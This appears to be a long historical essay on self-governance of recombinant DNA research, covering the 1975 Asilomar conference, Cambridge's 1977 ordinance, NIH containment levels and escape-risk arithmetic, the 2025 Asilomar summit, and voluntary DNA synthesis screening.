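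The votes against show that dissent was possible, but a show of hands in front of colleagues and reporters is a poor way to find out how many others disagreed. Dworkin compares the meeting to a town meeting in colonial New England, where a few leaders proposed and everyone else ratified. The participants ate and lodged together, had a deadline, and wanted to get back to their experiments. Grace also reports a harsher claim by Henry Bourne, a historian of the period who relied on the recollections of Cohen and Herbert Boyer. Bourne claimed that some scientists were afraid to speak or vote as they thought.

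### What the meeting left out

The organisers of the Asilomar conference deliberately excluded biological weapons and human genetic engineering. Commercial use also got little attention, although researchers from Merck, General Electric and other companies attended. Berg and Baltimore both told Grace that the meeting succeeded largely because it stuck to scientific questions. Berg had written in 2004 that the three-day agenda had to focus on the risks of experiments scientists were planning, and that the other issues could wait until they became "imminent and estimable".

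That is a reasonable answer about human genetic engineering, which was still far off in 1975. It works less well for weapons. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that the Soviet Union had just begun a large secret programme, and that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it, even though people thought the recent Biological Weapons Convention had dealt with the problem. One working group did warn of military uses and recommend a treaty to ban them. A longer discussion seems unlikely to have stopped the Soviet programme, but the danger was not remote.

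The answer is weakest on commerce. In November 1974, three months before the Asilomar meeting, Stanford filed for a patent on basic recombinant DNA techniques that Cohen and Boyer had developed. Both men spoke at the meeting. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that Berg already knew of the patent effort. Cobb writes that Berg was horrified to learn of it. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out then, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a scheme to get rich.

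Sheldon Krimsky, Susan Wright, Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who have studied the history and politics of biotechnology, object to the missing topics and also argue that scientists with a stake in the research defined the problem as one that only they could judge. The participants at Asilomar took up only the question of which laboratory barriers an experiment needs. Molecular biologists are obvious people to ask about that, but they have no special authority on who should control the power to alter living things, and for whose benefit.

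Krimsky complained that the Asilomar participants mainly assessed experiments they wanted to do, and did not consider commercial or other uses outside universities. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, reports Herbert Gottweis's argument that ranking experiments by risk let people dispute the safety of the work while molecular biologists stayed in charge. The Center for Genetics and Society published the view that Asilomar's real legacy is this model of self-government rather than its particular rules.

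Dworkin also noticed that nobody at the meeting discussed whether to give up the research altogether. He thought the question was already pointless, since the technique existed and scientists were excited about it. He concluded that a meeting of experts can moderate a technology that is on its way, but comes too late to decide whether anyone should develop it.

Berg and Baltimore reply that such a meeting can't settle ethical disputes, which is also why Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would suit newer controversies. This implies that the method works only where the dispute is mostly technical, which is close to what the critics say. The two sides differ over what should happen to the remaining questions. Berg expected others to take them up in time, but the organisers could not ensure this.

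In 1974 Baltimore described the coming meeting as a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he was sure would be too constricting, according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). He also acknowledged the tension between scientists' interests and the public's. On the question of motive, Berg again answers that the scientists raised the alarm themselves, and he adds that they let reporters watch them argue. His answer deserves some weight, since few professions invite the press to watch their disputes, but the embargo kept the public from reading about the debate until the vote was over.

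Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter that participants received on the Wednesday morning. It said that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, and that the pause should continue until the public had a part in the decision. Jonathan Beckwith, who had led the team that first isolated a gene, helped write the letter, so the critics included people who understood the science. Participants never formally discussed the letter at the meeting.

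Dworkin says the organisers had invited their opponents, who chose not to come. He thinks this was sensible because they were unlikely to block the statement, and their presence would have lent it legitimacy if they had compromised or been outvoted. Staying away left them free to criticise it. A drafting group can therefore reach near-unanimity partly because its strongest critics see no point in attending.

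### Judging one's own experiments

Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Berg attributed this to self-interest. Robert Pollack, who had first objected to Berg's experiment, said he would probably have explained away his own worries if his research had been at stake. Grace considers a more innocent explanation, that all the experiments were safe and each researcher was right about the one they knew best. In that case, a discussion among well-informed colleagues should have settled the matter quickly, but it didn't.

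Including several specialties in a meeting corrects for some of the drafters' bias. Fredrickson describes specialists in animal viruses, plasmids and bacterial viruses who each suspected that outsiders would restrict their field unfairly. Those outsiders were also the most likely to notice a risk that the specialists had persuaded themselves to dismiss. Mixing specialties doesn't correct a bias that everyone in the room shares, though, and nearly everyone at Asilomar wanted recombinant DNA research to continue.

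### The Cambridge review board

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave the question to people with no such stake. Early in 1976 Harvard announced a public meeting about renovating laboratory space, in a short newspaper notice that did not mention recombinant DNA. The university was planning a P3 laboratory, the second strictest of four levels of physical containment. Several of its own biologists objected, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to hear the internal debate. In June a local weekly, the *Boston Phoenix*, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover.

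Mayor Alfred Vellucci already enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the parking problem. He held two hearings and asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. Scheffler argues that Vellucci's theatrics obscured a serious point. Vellucci treated risk as a matter of public health, over which cities have broad legal powers, while the Asilomar scheme left it to laboratories to manage. When he asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if this were happening in his own town, the dean said he would sympathise.

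In July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the moratorium covered only experiments needing the two highest levels of physical containment. The council also asked for a review board.

The City of Cambridge (1976) let its manager, James Sullivan, choose the members, and he explained his reasoning in a letter to the council. He rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute had arisen among scientists, and knowledgeable ones without fixed views would be hard to find. He also rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He wanted residents who could look at the matter without bias.

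Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists the people Sullivan picked. They included the city's health commissioner, an infectious disease doctor, a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, and a businessman and former mayor. Krimsky, then at Tufts University, was also a member, so one of Asilomar's best-known critics helped to run the alternative to it. No member did recombinant DNA research.

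The board could hire scientific consultants, inspect laboratory plans and ask for reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. It worked as a kind of citizens' court, and its standard was that the research had to be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". The city gave the board two months, but it took more than four.

According to a newspaper report, *One city's concern*, the members concluded that neither the risks nor the benefits were properly known. They still recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with extra conditions, much as the scientists at Asilomar had allowed the work with precautions. The members cannot have applied the reasonable-doubt standard literally, because nobody could prove research safe if its risks were unknown.

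In February 1977 the council voted 9 to 0 to turn the recommendations into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) went beyond the federal rules in several ways:

- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train all its laboratory staff.
- Its safety committee had to include a technician and a community representative whom the city approved.
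- Experiments at the P3 level also needed weakened organisms that NIH had certified.
- Institutions had to test organisms for antibiotic resistance, try to detect any that survived in workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses.
- A new city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories.
- The city banned experiments that needed stricter containment than this.

Unlike the 1976 NIH Guidelines, the ordinance applied to everyone in the city, regardless of who funded them. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

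Many of these additions concern things that laboratory heads may overlook, such as whether technicians have any training and who is told if one falls ill. None of the additions required a better estimate of the danger than the scientists had. The Harvard Crimson reports that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, prominent Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work.

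However, wider membership didn't produce a much wider agenda. The board wrote that the philosophical issues raised by genetic engineering were outside its remit, though its members could have had no professional reason to avoid them. This is some evidence against the view that scientists' interests alone explain Asilomar's narrow focus, since a group with a practical decision to make and a deadline will also narrow the question.

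The ordinance also turned out to be good for business, which few biologists had expected in 1976. Scheffler found that biotechnology companies came to prefer towns with rules, because the rules made public opposition less of a financial risk. By 2024, ninety communities in Greater Boston had regulated recombinant DNA, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Nobody can say how much of this the rules caused, because Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, but local control clearly did not drive the industry away.

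### The 2025 summit

In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents came to Asilomar for a meeting called the Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. Its main organisers were Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford. Cobb, who took part, describes a deliberate attempt to correct the narrow range of participants at the 1975 meeting. A fifth of the participants in 2025 were younger researchers. Social scientists, policymakers, members of Indigenous communities, and campaigners for and against genetically modified crops also attended.

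The agenda was also broader, with five themes: pathogens and biological weapons, AI and biotechnology, synthetic cells and mirror life, the release of engineered organisms, and public involvement. Working groups met in parallel, and participants could move between them. Cobb found that no single discussion could bring everything together as the final morning's had in 1975.

The summit ended without a common statement. The organisers soon saw that they couldn't get one for each theme either, so participants wrote nearly 30 separate texts, which they called "entreaties" so that people could endorse one without accepting every detail. Drafting, revision and endorsement took another three months, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The organisers published each text that at least 10 per cent of attendees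 endorsed, and 27 met that threshold.

The threshold for passing an entreaty was very low. About 30 people could pass one that the other 270 had not endorsed, and two incompatible entreaties could both pass. A funder or government can therefore take an entreaty as evidence that a proposal has some informed support, but not that the field supports it. Some are still useful. One condemns biological weapons, a subject the 1975 organisers had kept off the agenda. Another suggests what to examine before anyone releases an engineered organism, after participants learned that the US Environmental Protection Agency had no such framework. The entreaties on specific dangers are more detailed than those on reforming the economy around biotechnology, which are mainly aspirations. Two entreaties on the use of genetic engineering in conservation only set out the arguments on each side and express the hope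 that people will work together.

Cobb reports that even with this agenda, nobody debated human genetic engineering, research that makes viruses more dangerous, or gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population. The organisers had expressly raised the virus research, and critics of gene drives were present. Some topics evidently go undiscussed because nobody at a meeting wants to spend time on them, even though no one has ruled them out.

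The wider guest list did not satisfy the strongest critics either. Partway through the summit, 49 organisations and 41 individuals had signed a statement rejecting it as "a closed-door event of screened participants" that favoured people who stood to gain. GMWatch, a signatory critical of genetically modified crops, says that several scientists with critical views applied and did not get in. The signatories want governments to regulate biotechnology on the precautionary principle, through regulators with political authority and independent finances. No guest list would have met that demand, because they object to scientists regulating themselves at all.

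Wider participation does not necessarily make agreement harder. About 150 people produced one text in 1975 and 300 produced 27 in 2025, but in Cambridge a board made up mostly of non-scientists agreed on stricter rules than the scientists had, and the council adopted them unanimously. The board only had to decide whether a certain kind of research could go on in one city, whereas the 2025 summit took on the future of an entire industry. The board also had two advantages that are hard to copy. Sullivan had kept committed partisans off it, with the possible exception of Krimsky, and NIH had already written the technical rules, so the members could concentrate on what those rules had missed.

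## Matching precautions to risks that cannot yet be measured

The technical rules that the Cambridge board adopted from NIH grew out of two principles from the 1975 meeting. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that scientists should make containment an essential part of designing an experiment, and that its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

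Under the first principle, a biologist considers the risk of escape when choosing the bacterium, the DNA, the volume of culture and the room. A biologist who considers safety only after designing the experiment can change little besides the room.

Applying the second principle requires ranking experiments by risk, but nobody had measured the risks. The organisers admitted that estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted precautions to start strict and change as people learned more. The principle also sets only the relative strictness of precautions, so two biologists can agree that monkey DNA needs more care than frog DNA and still disagree about whether work with frog DNA should be done behind a locked door.

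### Four levels and a list of deferred experiments

The organisers described four levels of containment, each adding to the one below it.

| Level | A typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | No eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from a harmless frog into bacteria | No sucking liquid into pipettes by mouth; entry for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that throws up a fine spray |
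| Moderate | Putting random pieces of monkey DNA into bacteria | Gloves; cabinets for all transfers; air pressure below that of surrounding rooms; bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making a very virulent human pathogen resistant to another useful antibiotic | Air locks; showers and changes of clothing; treatment of air and waste; rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

A safety cabinet is a ventilated work box that draws air away from the worker and filters it. The minimal level requires little more than ordinary hygiene.

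The moderate level caused researchers the most trouble. To copy monkey DNA in bacteria, they needed a strain shown to be unable to thrive outside the laboratory, and in February 1975 scientists were still developing such strains. The organisers expected them soon, but until then these experiments in effect remained paused.

Berg and colleagues also put off three kinds of work altogether: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make something harmful to people, animals or plants. Singer's *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977) explains that NIH's longer 1976 list also ruled out making plant diseases more virulent, giving microbes certain kinds of drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally, and deliberately releasing any organism with recombinant DNA.

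Singer concedes that the strictest containment might have held many of these organisms. NIH prohibited the experiments anyway because a failure could be so harmful. So for these experiments, the drafters stopped matching precautions to risk and considered only the size of the possible disaster. The British guidelines of the same year took another reasonable approach and did not specifically prohibit any experiment.

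The guidance on experiments involving antibiotic resistance shows how much the precautions depended on judgement. Berg's committee asked scientists to defer some of these experiments in 1974, the Asilomar organisers allowed some in 1975 under moderate or high containment, and NIH prohibited the most worrying cases in 1976.

### How the drafters ranked the risks

NIH's advisory committee wrote in the Guidelines, reprinted in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), that people could guess at the hazards, speculate about them or vote on them, but could not know them without experiments. Singer (1977), in *Testimony/California State Legislature*, told legislators that many of the estimates involved "informed judgment". The drafters relied mainly on four considerations, some much better supported than others.

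The best evidence was about donors that cause disease or make toxins. Doctors had seen what botulism and Lassa fever do to people, and the Center for Disease Control had already sorted pathogens into classes by hazard. But this evidence was about whole organisms, and nobody knew how dangerous a piece of their DNA would be inside a gut bacterium. NIH therefore required at least the precautions that laboratories normally used for the most dangerous organism in the experiment.

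Biologists could also observe whether two species exchange genes in nature. If they do, Singer reasoned, joining their DNA in a laboratory is unlikely to produce a combination that has never occurred naturally. This is decent evidence that the combination isn't new, but only indirect evidence that it is safe. NIH itself attributed the rapid spread of drug resistance over the previous twenty years to natural gene exchange.

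The drafters used closeness to humans as a proxy for risk. Nobody had found that monkey DNA in bacteria did more harm than frog DNA. The drafters thought that monkey tissue was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, and that monkey genes might have an unwanted effect in a human body. Both ideas are plausible, but the drafters also assumed that a bacterium is more likely to use foreign DNA that resembles its own, which should make a monkey gene one of the less worrying things to put into *E. coli*. NIH knew of only one hint that a gene from anything more complex than a bacterium could work in bacteria, and that gene came from yeast.

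Viruses seem to have been the main worry. NIH set lower requirements for DNA from primate embryos, which are as closely related to people as adult primates are but less likely to have picked up viruses.

A larger culture has more cells and so more chances for one to escape, whatever the hazard turns out to be. This was a reason to limit volume, but the choice of 10 litres was a convention, since the risk does not jump at that point. Some laboratories insisted that they could contain larger volumes safely, and NIH let its advisory committee make exceptions for work of direct benefit to society.

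Most of the data the drafters lacked were about ecology. Berg and colleagues wrote that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outdoors, and even less about whether foreign DNA helps or hinders them. Molecular biologists generally did not do the experiments needed to find out, so they would need help from people who study infection and microbial ecology. NIH pointed out that a laboratory can easily measure leaked radiation, but had no simple general way to pick out an escaped bacterium among natural ones. The drafters therefore could not just set a level of precaution, measure what escaped and adjust the level.

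### Weakened bacteria and the P and EK scales

Berg and colleagues expected biological containment to limit the spread of recombinant DNA more than physical barriers would. Both the host bacterium and the carrier of the foreign DNA, usually a plasmid or a virus that infects bacteria, can have built-in handicaps. The host may need nutrients found only in a laboratory, and the carrier may be unable to move into other bacteria. Physical barriers depend on people using them correctly, but these handicaps remain even if the bacterium escapes.

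The usual host was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that biologists had studied for thirty years and that rarely settles in the human gut. Singer told the Californian legislators that if K-12 caused disease, all the molecular biologists "would long since have disappeared." This argument is fair for the ordinary strain, but it can't show how K-12 would behave with a gene it had never carried. K-12 also stays alive as it passes through the gut, which could give it time to transfer its plasmids to the bacteria that live there.

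NIH turned the four Asilomar levels into a scale of physical containment, P1 to P4, and added a scale of biological containment for *E. coli*, EK1 to EK3. (Today's biosafety levels for laboratories, and the safety levels that some AI companies define for their models, follow a similar pattern.) The levels were as follows:

- **P1:** standard practice on an open bench, in a room that the public may enter.
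- **P2:** limited entry, no children under 12, no pipetting by mouth, and cabinets for work that makes a lot of spray.
- **P3:** a laboratory closed off from public areas, with air flowing inwards and all open vessels in cabinets.
- **P4:** a separate building or sealed area, where people work through gloves attached to gas-tight cabinets and shower on the way out.
- **EK1:** ordinary K-12 with carriers that have little ability to spread.
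- **EK2:** a weakened combination of host and carrier that passes a survival test in the laboratory.
- **EK3:** an EK2 combination that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments.

The Center for Disease Control's laboratory manual listed 31 combinations of physical precautions. NIH's committee settled on four levels partly because nobody could estimate the risks accurately enough to justify finer distinctions.

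Every experiment needed a level on both scales. These were the main requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher puts a mixture of all an organism's DNA fragments into *E. coli* without knowing what most of them do:

| Source of the DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Plants that carry no known pathogen and make no dangerous product | P2 and EK1 |
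| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P3 and EK3, or P4 and EK2 |

A researcher who had purified a single piece of DNA to 99 per cent, and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, could drop one step on either scale. This rule and the choice offered for primate DNA both treated a better building and a weaker bacterium as interchangeable. This was convenient for laboratories, but nobody had measured whether a step on one scale reduced risk as much as a step on the other.

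The choice for primates was also largely theoretical. According to Singer, NIH had certified a few EK2 combinations by January 1977, but nobody had submitted an EK3 combination. Anyone who wanted to do a shotgun experiment with DNA from adult monkeys therefore needed a P4 laboratory. Fewer than 30 facilities in the United States could potentially qualify, and NIH estimated that building and equipping a small new one would cost about $750,000. Because of a guess about hidden viruses, only biologists with access to a P4 laboratory could do this work, at least until NIH relaxed the rules.

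### What a survival limit of one in 100 million allows

Singer's testimony puts the EK2 limit at one in 100 million. *Appendix I. Biological Containment*, part of a later edition of the NIH Guidelines, defines it more exactly for plasmids. Under laboratory conditions that imitate nature, no more than one host cell in 100 million may perpetuate the foreign DNA, either by surviving or by passing it to another organism. A cell that passes on its plasmid and then dies still counts toward the limit.

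Suppose someone spills a millilitre of culture containing a billion cells. At the limit of one cell in 100 million, the foreign DNA persists in about ten of them. A litre of the same culture contains a trillion cells, and the DNA persists in about 10,000. This is why the drafters cared about volume and didn't treat even a very good weakened strain as sufficient for every experiment.

Now add a physical barrier. NIH estimated that a suitable safety cabinet can reduce a worker's exposure by a factor of 10,000. If the cabinet worked equally well on the spill, the expected number of survivors to get out would be:

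1,000,000,000 cells × 1/100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.001

That is one surviving cell for every thousand spills of a millilitre. For a litre, the answer is one cell per spill.

This multiplication is valid only if the two barriers fail independently. Suppose that in one spill out of a thousand, a badly trained worker picks up a hardy strain by mistake and also leaves the cabinet switched off, so that up to a billion cells get out. Averaged over all spills, the release is then about a million cells per spill, a billion times the first estimate. Nobody would notice the error in the estimate for a long time, because the other 999 spills would release almost nothing. Making the weakened strain ten times weaker would hardly change the average, but training the worker might reduce it a great deal.

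The drafters knew that the biological barrier could be weaker in some people. K-12 may do better than usual in the gut of someone taking antibiotics or with certain digestive disorders, so NIH told such people to stay away from the work until they recovered. The limit was also based on laboratory tests, and Grace reports that the weakened bacteria were less crippled than scientists had believed.

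NIH published a similar calculation in 1976. For a hypothetical low-risk experiment, it assumed a 1 in 100 chance that an organism escapes, a 1 in 10,000 chance that it then survives, and a 1 in a million chance that it establishes itself somewhere it can multiply. The product is one in a trillion. NIH described each event as possible only if the earlier ones had happened, so multiplying is correct as long as each figure takes those earlier events into account. NIH could not estimate the later steps, such as whether the organism makes enough of a harmful protein to hurt anyone, so it treated them as certain, which was suitably cautious. But NIH recognised that a chance of one in a trillion per organism is less reassuring than it sounds, because a laboratory grows so many organisms; the litre of culture in the example above contains a trillion.

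Counting survivors also leaves out whether they then multiply or die out. Ten bacteria that double every hour will number more than a billion again after 27 hours. But NIH expected most escaped bacteria to dwindle, because foreign genes are usually a burden. It calculated that if a new organism makes up 90 per cent of a population but grows 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival, it will fall to one in a million within 207 generations, or a little over eight days at one generation an hour. The exceptions included genes that let a bacterium resist a drug or live on a nutrient its rivals can't use. So whether the gene helps the bacterium probably matters more than whether ten cells or 10,000 survive the spill.

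Some direct evidence suggested that accidents stay close to the laboratory. NIH cited an analysis of 36 reported outbreaks that began in laboratories between 1925 and 1975 and involved over 1,000 infections with known pathogens. The analysis found no infections among people who had never been in the building and had no connection with the laboratory. Almost all of the outbreaks happened in laboratories that had made no serious effort to control contaminated air and waste. This is encouraging, but the analysis would have missed any infection that spread through a town and was never traced to a laboratory.

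### Why halving the escape rate may not be enough

In Grace's example of monthly escapes, halving the rate halved the harm when the harm was mild, but it delayed a catastrophe by only about a month. That delay barely raises the chance of getting through a whole year without a catastrophe.

If escapes happen at random at an average rate *r*, the chance of at least one within a time *t* is 1 − e^(−*rt*). At an average of one escape a month, the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 160,000. Halving the rate raises that chance to only about 1 in 400.

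The result depends on how common escapes were to begin with. If a laboratory would otherwise have one escape in a thousand years, halving the rate over a ten-year project cuts the chance of disaster from about 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, so the precaution is almost as useful against disaster as it is against stomach aches. Even a short delay may be worthwhile if scientists use it to find out which organisms are dangerous.

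Where escapes are frequent and the harm is irreversible, precautions have to cut the rate enormously. A barrier that stopped all but one escape in 100 million would lengthen the wait for an escape from one month to about eight million years. But if all the precautions fail together once in every thousand escapes, the wait is only about 83 years, however weak the bacteria are the other 999 times. This is a good argument for the list of deferred experiments, because an organism can't escape if nobody has made it.

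### Organisms meant for release

NIH prohibited all deliberate release in 1976, so its scales did not have to cover organisms meant to live outdoors. Such organisms are now in use. Jonathan Silberg, a bioscientist at Rice University, told the university that nitrogen-fixing bacteria are used on millions of acres of American farmland, and that people used engineered bacteria to clean up a phenol spill in Estonia in 1989.

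*Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by an organiser of the 2025 summit's discussions on the subject, argues that the 1975 meeting led people to equate physical containment with safety. That view does not work for a bacterium that has to survive in a field to be useful. The people releasing it want the probabilities of escape, survival and establishment in NIH's calculation to be close to one. Its safety then depends on the later steps, such as whether it harms other organisms, for which NIH had no figures.

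Participants at the summit proposed environmental safety levels, which would guide deliberate releases as biosafety levels guide laboratory work. GMWatch, which was otherwise scornful of the event, reports that the discussion began with different levels for managed environments such as farms. This is a sensible start, since a farmer can at least monitor a field. But environmental levels would have to rank what an organism might do after release, whereas biosafety levels rank ways of containing it. An organism's effects depend partly on where it is released, so the same bacterium might need one level on a farm and another in a wetland.

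Built-in handicaps are also less clearly helpful outdoors. According to a presentation on the National Academies website, genes added for containment may themselves involve toxins or antibiotic resistance, and regulators must assess each added gene. Containment genes can also trigger regulation that the useful trait alone would not. On the 1976 scale, a weaker bacterium was always the safer choice, but a developer who plans to release one may have to show that the safeguard does more good than harm.

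Synthetic cells, which scientists assemble from non-living parts, may be even harder to place on a risk scale. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) describes some of them as falling between chemical systems and living organisms, which makes existing methods of weighing risks and benefits hard to apply. Some could also evolve or acquire new functions, so the appropriate safety level might change within a few years of release.

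## How funders, journals and suppliers turn a statement into a rule

The biologists at Asilomar ranked experiments by risk but could not make anyone follow the ranking. NIH could, because it paid for much of the research. A voluntary guideline usually needs a gatekeeper to bind people who would rather ignore it, meaning a body that can withhold something researchers need, such as money, materials or publication in a journal.

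### NIH attaches the rules to its grants

NIH asked its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) to turn the Asilomar statement into detailed rules. Peterson reports that 48 biologists at a Cold Spring Harbor workshop protested the RAC's lax draft of summer 1975 in a letter, and Berg objected too. NIH then formed a new drafting group with more cautious members, and in December the RAC tightened the rules after several days of argument.

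Fredrickson, by then the NIH director, also wanted comments from people outside the field, so he put the draft before a second committee of 20 people. Only four were scientists familiar with molecular biology. The others included two college students, two ethicists and a federal judge. A colleague warned him that scientists waiting for the rules were "close to mutiny". Lawyers and environmental groups warned that someone would sue if NIH issued the rules without a study of their environmental impact. Fredrickson issued the Guidelines in June 1976, and they were already in force when he released a draft of the study in August.

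NIH had no legal authority to regulate anyone. Its lawyers told Fredrickson that it could not even make "rules" in the federal legal sense. This suited the scientists, who had asked for guidelines rather than regulations. But NIH could decide what its money paid for, so it made compliance with the Guidelines a condition of its grants, and grantees who did not comply could lose their funding. NIH could impose and revise this condition without a vote in Congress.

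NIH didn't have enough staff to inspect laboratories, so it relied on committees at the universities, now called institutional biosafety committees. Their members could see what their colleagues were doing, but they also worked for an institution that could lose money if NIH learned of a breach. That gave them a good reason to prevent breaches and some reason to keep quiet about any that happened. NIH had a similar conflict because it both promoted the research and policed it. But it had more experts on recombinant DNA than any other federal agency, and the scientists trusted it.

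*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) treats the Guidelines as four decades of successful self-regulation. "Self-regulation" is a generous term, because scientists wrote most of the technical content but a government agency decided what to adopt and controlled the money.

### Britain requires laboratories to give notice

In March 1973 a visiting technician caught smallpox at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and passed it to people outside, two of whom died. The accident was still on British minds when Berg's committee published its appeal the next year. Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments the appeal named, and a working party under Lord Ashby began to weigh the benefits and hazards of the work.

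In 1976 the British government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which advised laboratories on precautions for particular experiments. Its members included scientists, trade unionists and representatives of the public. Two years later, regulations under health and safety law required anyone planning genetic manipulation work to notify the group and the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator.

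Britain left most of the detailed precautions for gene splicing as advice, but required by law that anyone doing the work give notice. This applied to companies with no public funding as well as to universities. In the United States, a company could splice genes without informing any federal agency, at least until it had a product to sell.

### Companies and the bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced bills to close this gap in 1977 and 1978, but none passed. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a new federal commission to regulate recombinant DNA, while Representative Paul Rogers wanted the health department to do it. Both bills would have covered private companies. Legislators disagreed about who should be in charge and whether federal rules should override stricter local ones such as those in Cambridge. Scientists lobbied hard to keep oversight with NIH, and new evidence was making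 the hazards look smaller.

Companies had generally said that they would follow the Guidelines anyway. While the bills were pending, they did so partly to show that a law was unnecessary. They also had to consider lawsuits. A company whose organism escaped and hurt someone would be easier to defend in court if it had followed the national standard.

According to Peterson, Joseph Califano, the health secretary, also had the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their makers had followed the NIH Guidelines. A company that hoped to sell insulin made by bacteria therefore had to follow them even if it took no money from NIH. The requirement did not bind companies that never brought a medicine to market.

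Suppliers had made an earlier, much weaker attempt. In the summer of 1974, a company shipped DNA-cutting enzymes to Maxine Singer's laboratory with a printed notice. It stated that the company had supplied them on the understanding that nobody would use them for the experiments Berg's committee wanted to defer. But the same enzyme can cut monkey DNA or frog DNA, so the seller could not tell from the order which experiments the buyer planned.

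### Why companies that make DNA can check their orders

A company that makes DNA to order knows much more about what it is selling. The customer sends a sequence of DNA's four chemical letters, and the company can compare it with those of known pathogens and toxins before making the molecule. The company also has the customer's name, delivery address and payment, so it can check whether the customer is a real laboratory with a plausible use for the order.

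When the industry began to organise, only about 50 companies, mostly in the United States, Germany and China, could make long pieces of DNA, according to *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology. *Safety by design* cites a 2007 review that judged screening by these companies to be the most effective and practical way to reduce the risk of misuse.

In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook in New York made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which made the danger hard to dismiss. Some DNA suppliers soon began checking orders voluntarily. In June 2006, a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a harmless piece of the smallpox genome, and received it at a house in London. The piece was 78 letters long, out of about 185,000 in the whole genome, which is far too little to make the virus. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States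 nucleic acid screening policies*, explain that many suppliers then checked only some orders or none, and generally did not check pieces that short. The story embarrassed the industry, and seven companies formed a consortium that summer to agree on security practices.

The reporter had also tried to get smallpox parts from iGEM, a student competition in genetic engineering. Its president, Randy Rettberg, was suspicious but did not report the request. Oye (2012), in *Proactive and Adaptive Governance of Emerging Risks*, argues that if Rettberg had called the FBI, the story would have lost its point and the companies would probably not have acted. This is speculative, since some of them were already checking orders, but a gatekeeper may need a public failure before it acts.

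### Two rival standards in 2009

The companies then had to agree on how thorough the checks should be. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so the software raises many false alarms. Someone with a biology degree has to review them, which costs money.

Five German firms formed the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) in 2007. Under their draft code, software compared each order with GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, and an expert then judged the closest match. If the match looked worrying, the company investigated the customer before making the DNA. Progress Educational Trust's *First synthetic biology code of conduct launched* adds that companies had to confirm a client was a registered business or recognised academic institution, and that the code advised them to keep records for at least eight years.

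In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, announced a cheaper plan. Their software would compare orders with a prepared list of dangerous sequences, without review by a human expert. This would be faster, but it would miss any dangerous sequence that wasn't on the list. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war".

Critics pointed out that many companies were already doing more than GeneArt and DNA2.0's plan required, and by September the two companies had withdrawn it. The IASB finished its code on 3 November. On 19 November GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined three other companies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol closely resembled the IASB code and required an expert to review possible matches. The five founders together had 80 per cent of the market, according to *Gene synthesis companies establish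 measures to counter bioterrorism* (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009).

The biggest customers probably helped to settle the matter. Loke reports in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* that large pharmaceutical companies used their buying power to press DNA makers to screen both orders and customers. Drug companies are more exposed to regulators and public anger than a small firm little known outside biology, and they did not want a scandal in their supply chain. They could also easily afford slightly more expensive DNA, so a cheaper standard would have given DNA makers little commercial advantage with them.

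### What the government asked for in 2010

The US government could have made screening compulsory from the start. In December 2006 its biosecurity advisory board recommended that all suppliers be required to meet common standards and that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that did. An interagency group preferred voluntary guidance because officials could update it more easily and would not need to build a system to enforce it.

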